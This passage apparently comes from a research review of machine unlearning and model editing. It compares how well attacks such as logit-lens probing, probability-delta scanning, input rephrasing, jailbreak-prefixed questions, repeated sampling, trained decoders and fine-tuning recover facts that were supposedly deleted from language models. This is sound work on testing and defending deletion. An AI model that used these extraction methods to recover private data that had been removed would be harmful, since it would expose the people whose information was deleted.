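
Patil and colleagues attribute improvements of this kind to "more aggressive" editing, which they reject because of the damage it does. They put that damage at 4.7 points for random facts and 27.8 for neighboring ones, figures that match no row in their appendix exactly but are closest to this experiment. Aggressive editing cannot be the whole explanation. Fact Erasure did just as much damage with this editor, yet the attack succeeded more often than it did against Fact Erasure with ROME, which lowered neighborhood accuracy by only 8.7 points. The improvement here came from the paraphrases, perhaps because fine-tuning can adjust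 the whole matrix instead of adding one correction for one key.

On GPT2-XL, though, paraphrase training with the same editor gave no benefit. The attack succeeded 52.7% of the time with paraphrase training and 50.4% without it, with similar Rewrite Scores and a neighborhood loss of about 3 points in both cases. Paraphrase training may help only when the edit is heavy as well as flexible, but two conflicting experiments are not enough to establish that.

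Some of the difficulty may also come from ROME's code. ROME's inventors described it as averaging the key over versions of the prompt with other text in front, which should make an edit less sensitive to wording. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) showed that the original code did not do this consistently, and that correcting it produced edits that generalized better. Patil and colleagues had already published their results, so their ROME edits probably had the same flaw.

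Later work shows that deletion can carry over to new wordings, but suggests that training on paraphrases may not be the reason. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the answers to 100 questions about lesser-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars. They trained on five paraphrases of each question and tested on fifteen others, each asked both alone and after a few unrelated questions and answers. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every version.

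By this standard, the original model contained 76% of the facts. The paper's own method, JensUn, reduced this to 0% by training the model to reply "No idea" while keeping its other replies close to the original. Three of the older methods tested reduced it to 6% or less without destroying the model, but the quality of its replies fell considerably.

The researchers then trained without paraphrases for six times as many epochs, to keep the total amount of training the same. JensUn again reached 0%, and the other methods they retested came within a few points of their earlier results. This suggests the amount of training mattered more than the variety of wordings. Variety did help preserve other knowledge with a method called NPO, where accuracy on related questions was 45% with paraphrases and 14% without.

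Singh and colleagues describe model editing as a different setup from theirs. Their test is also easier in one respect, because Patil's attacker samples five replies to each paraphrase. A model that resists rephrased questions may still hold the knowledge. One of Singh's methods lowered the score to 1%, but fine-tuning the model on unrelated data raised it to 40%.

### The results across all three attacks

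Max-entropy with ROME reduces whitebox success on GPT-J to between 1.7% and 2.9%, but the rephrasing attack still succeeds 27.9% of the time on CounterFact and 18.5% on zsRE. In their slides, Patil and colleagues say that the blackbox rate "seems unchanged" with the whitebox defense. That is fair on CounterFact when compared with Empty Response, where the attack succeeds 29.0% of the time. Compared with Fact Erasure, max-entropy made the rephrasing attack more successful in six of the seven ROME and MEMIT settings.

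Removing an answer from the hidden states for one wording of a prompt does not necessarily remove it for another, because the loss uses only the logit-lens distributions at the end of the training prompt. A prompt that ends in "the country of" produces different hidden states at its end, so a vector that flattens the distributions after "is in" may leave a clear peak at "Spain" after "the country of".

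The paper's headline result of 2.4% applies only to the wording used in the edit, because both whitebox attacks read the hidden states for that same prompt. Anyone who has the weights can also sample replies to paraphrases, and would then recover about 28% of the CounterFact facts. They might recover more by applying the logit lens to the paraphrases. The paper tests neither this attack nor the corresponding defense, a max-entropy loss over several wordings.

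Some of the 28% may be lucky guesses. These may help the rephrasing attack more than the whitebox attacks, because a model asked for a country will mostly name countries.

A defender can't choose which attack to face, so it makes sense to judge each objective by the attack that succeeds most often against it. The next table shows which objective has the lowest worst-case attack success rate in each ROME and MEMIT setting.

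| Model, editor, dataset | Best objective | Most successful attack against it | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, CounterFact | Fact Erasure | Probability delta | 25.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | Head-projection defense | Input rephrasing | 42.8 |
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | Max-entropy defense | Input rephrasing | 18.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | Max-entropy defense | Head projection | 39.9 |
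| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | Fact Erasure | Input rephrasing | 51.4 |
| GPT2-XL, ROME, CounterFact | Empty Response | Probability delta | 34.3 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | Head-projection defense | Probability delta | 41.3 |

In every setting and under every defense objective, at least one attack recovers 18.5% or more of the facts. An attacker who combined the candidates from all three attacks would do at least as well. On GPT-J with ROME and CounterFact, where max-entropy has its best-known result, the strongest attack recovers slightly fewer facts under Fact Erasure (25.4%) than under max-entropy (27.9%), though Fact Erasure damages neighboring facts more.

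The attack that a defense is weakest against also varies. With max-entropy on Llama-2-7B, the rephrasing attack succeeds 52.9% of the time, but both whitebox attacks stay below 5%. With max-entropy and ROME on GPT2-XL, the rephrasing attack succeeds 4.7% of the time and the probability delta attack 41.4%. In an extreme case, Error Injection with ROME on GPT-J and CounterFact gives almost no protection against whitebox attacks but has the lowest success rate for the rephrasing attack of the six objectives.

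### What changed between the preprint and the conference paper

In both the September 2023 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2024, Patil and colleagues report that no single defense worked against every attack, and they call deletion a "tractable but difficult" problem. The two versions have the same main results table but differ in emphasis.

In the preprint's list of findings, Patil and colleagues report good news about unforeseen attacks, then warn that defenses may be "always playing catch-up to new attack methods". The conference version keeps the good news but omits the warning, along with a remark that it is difficult to fully delete even a single fact.

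Some of these cuts may have been made to save space, since the conference version is shorter. The introduction's change from "fare worse" to "fare well", on attacks that the defenses were not designed for, is harder to explain by length. The preprint's wording fits the full set of results better, because the evidence that defenses transfer to such attacks comes mainly from max-entropy with ROME on GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. The conference version adds GPT2-XL fine-tuning results, which count against paraphrase training.

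The best support for "tractable", the more optimistic half of the shared verdict, is the low success rate of whitebox attacks on the prompt used for the edit. Patil and colleagues describe protection against both whitebox and blackbox attacks as "an open problem" on their conference poster.

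## Later tests on images, private data and learned probes

In the 2024 experiments, max-entropy was the best defense against whitebox attacks on GPT-J, and training on paraphrases didn't help. Both results reversed when Patil, Hase and Bansal, with three new co-authors, tried the same objectives on a model that takes images as well as text.

### Questions about images

In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, the researchers deleted answers from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a language model connected to an image encoder. Their test set, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 questions about photographs, each with a one-token answer, plus altered images and rewordings for each question. An image generator produced the hardest images from a description of the original, and the hardest rewordings put a jailbreak prompt (text meant to get around a model's refusals) before the question. One attack combines an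 altered image with a reworded question. The attack budget was again 20.

The editor was LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix instead of the whole matrix. With the setting used here, the addition is $ba^{T}$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors that LoRA learns by gradient descent. ROME's correction has the same form, but ROME computes $a$ from the subject's key, so the objective can influence only $b$.

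The table gives attack success rates, accuracy loss on random questions and Rewrite Scores, in percent.

| Objective | Head projection | Probability delta | Reworded question | Image and question changed | Random Δ-Acc | Rewrite Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Response | 77.7 | 93.0 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 4.5 | 96.5 |
| Fact Erasure | 30.0 | 29.6 | 39.0 | 45.5 | 0.1 | 95.6 |
| Error Injection | 42.3 | 47.7 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 4.6 | 89.5 |
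| Head-projection defense | 3.6 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 15.7 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| Max-entropy defense | 18.5 | 18.1 | 40.2 | 43.1 | 2.9 | 88.3 |
| Input-rephrasing defense | 15.9 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 32.2 | 0.4 | 97.4 |

The head-projection defense performs best against every attack. Its worst result, 15.7%, is lower than the worst-case rate of any defense in the 2024 ROME and MEMIT experiments, though the data and the editor are different.

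Max-entropy may have performed poorly because its edit was weak. Its Rewrite Score is 88.3, compared with 99.9 for the head-projection defense, so it leaves roughly a hundred times as much of the answer's original probability. Weak edits may also explain its poor results with MEMIT in 2024. The researchers suggest that information is better hidden when the model is uncertain about the answer, but max-entropy did worse than the head-projection defense even though it targets uncertainty more directly.

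The input-rephrasing defense worked in these later tests, which supports the view that ROME largely caused its failure in 2024. The researchers trained it only on the easiest rewordings, which add an irrelevant opening such as "The following is a blogpost." Even so, paraphrases written by DIPPER succeeded 18.6% of the time against it, compared with 36.7% under Fact Erasure. The head-projection defense, trained on a single wording, resisted new wordings even better.

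The damage test is weaker than the 2024 one, which may make the head-projection defense look better than it is. In CounterFact, neighboring facts share the deleted answer, so an edit that stopped GPT-J from ever saying "Spain" would fail on them. In UnLOK-VQA, the researchers chose neighboring images so that the answer changes, and neighboring questions are about another part of the picture. An edit that only blocked the word "forest" would pass both tests. The head-projection defense lost only 0.7 points on neighboring images, compared with 12.0 for max-entropy, but this doesn't rule out an edit of that kind.

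It is also unclear what some of these edits delete. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "What kind of habitat is shown?" and the answer is "forest". A model could still recognize a forest in the photograph after losing everything it learned from text about forests, so blocking that answer is closer to impairing the model's vision than to removing a private fact.

The researchers also tried editing the projector, the component that translates image features for the language model. With the head-projection defense, the combined attack succeeded 57.3% of the time after this edit, compared with 15.7% when they edited a layer of the language model.

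The two attacks tested, head projection and the combined attack, succeeded less often on LLaVA-v1.5-13B than on the 7B model. The researchers suggest that deletion may be more robust in larger models, but they compared only two models. They tested only Fact Erasure on the 13B model because the head-projection defense is more sensitive to its settings, so the result doesn't show whether that defense improves with scale.

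### Memorized emails and numbers

CounterFact, zsRE and UnLOK-VQA contain no private data. In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) tested the two hidden-state defenses on text that resembles what people would ask a developer to delete. They searched 15,000 passages from a public training set and found 205 email addresses and 203 long web addresses that Llama-3-8B could reproduce exactly. They also found 357 phone numbers, none of which the model could reproduce. To test numerical data, they invented social security numbers and fine-tuned the model to memorize them.

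This test is harder than the original in several ways. The researchers deleted many items, either 50 email or web addresses or half of the invented numbers, before measuring anything. Their attacks also cover every layer and take 100 candidates per layer. The test is easier in one respect, because an address is several tokens long and an attacker needs all of them. The researchers therefore targeted only the two rarest tokens in each item and scored the better hidden of the two.

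Let $r_t$ be the rank of a target token $t$ among the model's predictions. Its score is $r_t/100$ if it ranks in the top 100 and 1 otherwise. *Efficacy* is the higher score of the two target tokens. *Specificity* is the share of other memorized items that the model still reproduces exactly. The Unlearning Score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

$$\text{Unlearning Score} = \frac{2}{1/\text{efficacy} + 1/\text{specificity}}$$

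For the invented numbers, the mean also includes efficacy on prompts that the edit did not use.

The researchers compared the 2024 defenses with a new method, REVS. Like the 2024 losses, REVS uses the output matrix $U$ to find where a model promotes the target token, but it doesn't use gradients. In each relevant layer, it selects columns of an MLP matrix that are active for the prompt and associated with the token. It converts each selected column $n$ into vocabulary scores, $Un$, lowers the target's score, and converts the result back with an inverse of $U$. Because this inverse is approximate, REVS repeats these steps until the token's rank is low enough.

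| Model and data | Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Unlearning Score | Resistance Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, emails | Max-entropy | 69.8 | 20.2 | 31.1 | 72.8 |
| | Head projection | 64.3 | 20.4 | 30.8 | 70.3 |
| | REVS | 59.7 | 65.7 | 62.4 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, web addresses | Max-entropy | 32.9 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 44.9 |
| | Head projection | 26.3 | 7.3 | 11.3 | 37.8 |
| | REVS | 78.2 | 30.9 | 44.3 | 82.8 |
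| Llama-3-8B, social security numbers | Max-entropy | 5.2 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 13.6 |
| | Head projection | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| | REVS | 98.9 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 99.3 |
| GPT-J, emails | Max-entropy | 34.6 | 57.9 | 43.6 | 54.8 |
| | Head projection | 82.6 | 75.6 | 78.8 | 79.9 |
| | REVS | 97.2 | 69.0 | 80.7 | 83.5 |

In the email test on Llama-3-8B, REVS scored twice as high as the older defenses because its edits were more specific. Both older defenses stopped the model from reproducing about four-fifths of the emails it was supposed to keep. Max-entropy hid the target emails slightly better than REVS did.

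That may not matter if the purpose is to protect privacy, because the emails in the comparison set are as private as the deleted ones and a developer might be glad to lose them too. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 62.2 before editing, 62.1 after the email deletions with max-entropy and 61.8 after those with REVS. Specificity is still useful because it can show that an edit has spread to similar text, which a broad test can miss.

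On social security numbers, both older defenses failed completely. With max-entropy, even the better hidden of the two tokens still ranked around fifth on average, yet the model could reproduce almost none of the other numbers. (The components imply an Unlearning Score of at most 2.6, not the reported 5.1, but either would be a failure.)

The Resistance Score is the harmonic mean of results from three attacks, each scored at the layer where the target is most exposed. The first attack checks the most and least probable logit-lens tokens, the second looks for large changes between layers, and the third repeats the first with random characters inserted in the prompt. On Llama-3-8B's emails, the three methods differ by less than the variation between test splits.

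The second attack adds almost nothing to this comparison. The *unedited* model scored 91 out of 100 against it, so the attack could rarely find an email that the model was ready to print. Patil and colleagues' version almost always succeeded on an effectively unedited GPT-J. The results probably differ because the REVS version compares raw scores between layers instead of probabilities, and raw scores can change a lot for tokens that have almost no chance of appearing.

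The head-projection defense did far better on GPT-J, where it nearly matched REVS and preserved more of the other emails. It also protected all layers evenly, scoring 82.6 both for efficacy at the final output and against the logit-lens attack. REVS scored 97.2 at the output but 81.1 at its most exposed layer. Max-entropy was much weaker, as it was on LLaVA.

Ashuach and colleagues ran these comparisons while proposing a competing method. They searched widely for good settings for each method, using the same score to choose them, but they had to adapt the older defenses. An email often has no clear subject for the editor to use as a key, so they used the last characters of the prompt instead. They also edited several early layers at once, which had worked poorly for max-entropy in 2024. The failure on numbers therefore shows that the defenses did not carry over to this set-up, but they might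 have worked with a different editor.

REVS also requires large edits to the model. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) reran it on 634 memorized passages in another model, OLMo-7B, and found that making only the first five or twenty changes did not preserve the method's full effect.

### What repeated sampling recovers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, apply the idea of an attack budget to a single prompt asked many times. If $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th reply, from 0 (no leak) to 1 (the full answer), then

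$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

When each reply is either right or wrong, this is the chance that at least one of $k$ replies contains the answer. Its average over questions equals Attack-Success@$B$ for an attacker who collects $B=k$ replies.

To estimate it, the researchers draw $n=200$ replies. If $c$ of them contain the answer, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

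If 4 of the 200 replies leak the answer, a test that samples one reply would find it 2% of the time. The chance rises to 35% with 20 replies and 79% with 64. Most unlearning tests use only the model's most probable reply, so they can miss a leak of this size.

Leak@k also supplies the control that the 2024 paper lacks. One of its benchmarks, TOFU, consists of questions about 200 fictional authors. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 20. They can also train a model that never sees those 20 and ask it the same questions. With 64 replies per question, the original model leaked on 84.4% of the questions about those 20, but the model that had never seen the answers scored 56.5%. Many of the second model's successes must be lucky guesses or the result of lenient scoring.

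This makes zero a misleading target. The researchers' method, RULE, repeatedly samples replies during training and adds those that leak to the material the model must forget. It reduced the TOFU figure to 2.9%, so the model avoids correct answers that a model without that knowledge would often guess. An attacker might notice which plausible answer never appears. The head-projection defense could create a similar clue, because it pushes "Spain" out of the top candidates but need not push out related words.

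RULE did less well on MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles. Leakage over 64 replies fell from 94% to 64%, while the score on material the model should have kept fell from 0.32 to 0.20.

### Decoders trained to find the answer

Both 2024 losses measure hidden states through the logit lens, which always uses the model's own output matrix. A hidden state can contain information that the logit lens doesn't reveal. For example, suppose that moving a hidden state in some direction adds 5 to the score of every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens gives the same probabilities as before, because they depend only on differences between scores. A different decoder could still be trained to detect the movement and decode it as "Spain".

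Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, make this precise. Let $v$ be a direction in the hidden state, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the output matrix is from treating $v$ as an equal shift to all words. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ for sensitive content $S$. If the remaining variation along $v$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$, then

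$$I(S;\text{output}) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;\text{hidden state}) \ge \tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $N$ measures the spread of $\mu_S$. For the output, $I$ is conditioned on the preceding text. The second bound doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, so the hidden state can reveal a great deal even when the output reveals nothing. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that it happens in any particular model.

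To check real models, the researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer, starting from a copy of the output matrix. They used 80% of the forgotten questions and their answers for training and the rest for testing. Across three benchmarks and several unlearning methods, the decoders often recovered more than the models' replies revealed. For example, a model trained to forget a news story gave 2004 as the year of a stag party, while the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. Some of the recovered answers may be guesses, as with leak@k, because a decoder trained on most of the questions about an author can learn what sort of answers to expect.

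The researchers then trained models against such decoders, a method they call PARS. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $\phi$ the decoders' weights, and $P_\ell(\theta,\phi)$ the error of the decoder at layer $\ell$ when it tries to reproduce the forgotten text. PARS solves

$$\min_\theta\left[F(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}P_\ell(\theta,\phi^*)\right], \qquad \phi^*=\arg\min_\phi \sum_{\ell\in L}P_\ell(\theta,\phi)$$

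$F$ is an ordinary forgetting loss (NPO in these experiments), $R$ is the error on material the model should retain, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The decoders learn to extract the text as well as possible, and the model learns to make even the best decoders fail.

Like the 2024 losses, PARS averages over a chosen set of layers. But its decoders adapt as the model changes, so hiding the answer from one fixed decoder is not enough. It covers answers of any length, and its objective includes the material the model should retain. It changes all the model's weights instead of making a small edit for one fact. PARS added about two hours of training on each benchmark.

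The table compares PARS with NPO alone and with SAM, a version of NPO designed to withstand later fine-tuning. "Relearning" means 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten material. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Method | Leakage over 64 replies | Forgotten questions, after relearning | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Original model | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
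| | NPO | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| | PARS | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |
| MUSE-News | Original model | 96.4 | – | 55.2 |
| | NPO | 90.9 | 50.1 | 41.8 |
| | SAM | 83.3 | 50.1 | 42.6 |
| | PARS | 80.6 | 45.3 | 41.7 |

These gains are much smaller than the researchers claim. In their list of contributions, they say that PARS achieves "perfect" forgetting on TOFU and reduces leakage over 64 replies by 82.7%. But in their results, 13.0% of single replies still leak, and leakage over 64 replies is about 13% lower than in the original model. They also report that, after relearning, PARS reproduces 61% less forgotten text than SAM and scores 19% lower on questions about it, but their figures give reductions of 35% and 10%.

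If the 56.5% from the model that never saw the TOFU answers is the right floor, PARS closed a little over a third of the gap between the original model and that floor. The comparison is rough because NPO's leakage differs by seven points between the two papers. PARS also leaked far more than RULE on both benchmarks. The PARS paper doesn't compare the two methods, although its authors include most of RULE's team.

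Reisizadeh and colleagues cite the 2024 paper but didn't test its defenses. A trained decoder might recover answers that max-entropy or the head-projection defense hides from the logit lens. The edited GPT-J models would be good ones to test this on, because the rephrasing attack already shows that much of the information survives max-entropy.

### Fine-tuning after the deletion

People who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it, which can accidentally undo a deletion. In the UnLOK-VQA experiments, the researchers fine-tuned each edited model on unrelated data and then repeated the head projection attack. The attack's success rate against the head-projection defense rose from 3.6% to 12.1%, although another table in the paper gives 5.2% for what appears to be the same test. Against max-entropy it rose from 18.5% to 25.3%, and against Fact Erasure from 30.0% to 41.2%.

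*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found no such recovery in a small test with a planted secret. Fine-tuning on text from the same domain, without the secret, kept the secret's probability below 0.3% for all fifty steps. But the study counted a secret as recovered only when its probability passed 90%. A much smaller rise could matter in Patil's test, where the attacker gets twenty candidates.

Attacks that use examples of the forgotten material are more effective. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied methods that push a model's hidden states away from hazardous knowledge. With several of these methods, the logit lens at the last layer recovered almost nothing, and accuracy on four-option cybersecurity questions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on five examples often restored accuracy to near the original model's level. Deeb and Roger's results, in which the attacker relearned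 some facts and recovered others, also support this conclusion.

Training on the secret itself is a less informative test, because an attacker who can do that already knows the answer. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a single step of such training reversed one edit, and the paper takes this as evidence that the secret was never gone. The step counts don't include a model that never learned the secret, so it is unclear how much of that speed came from leftover traces and how much from ordinary learning. A separate probe provides stronger evidence because it could still read the secret perfectly from the edited model before any retraining.
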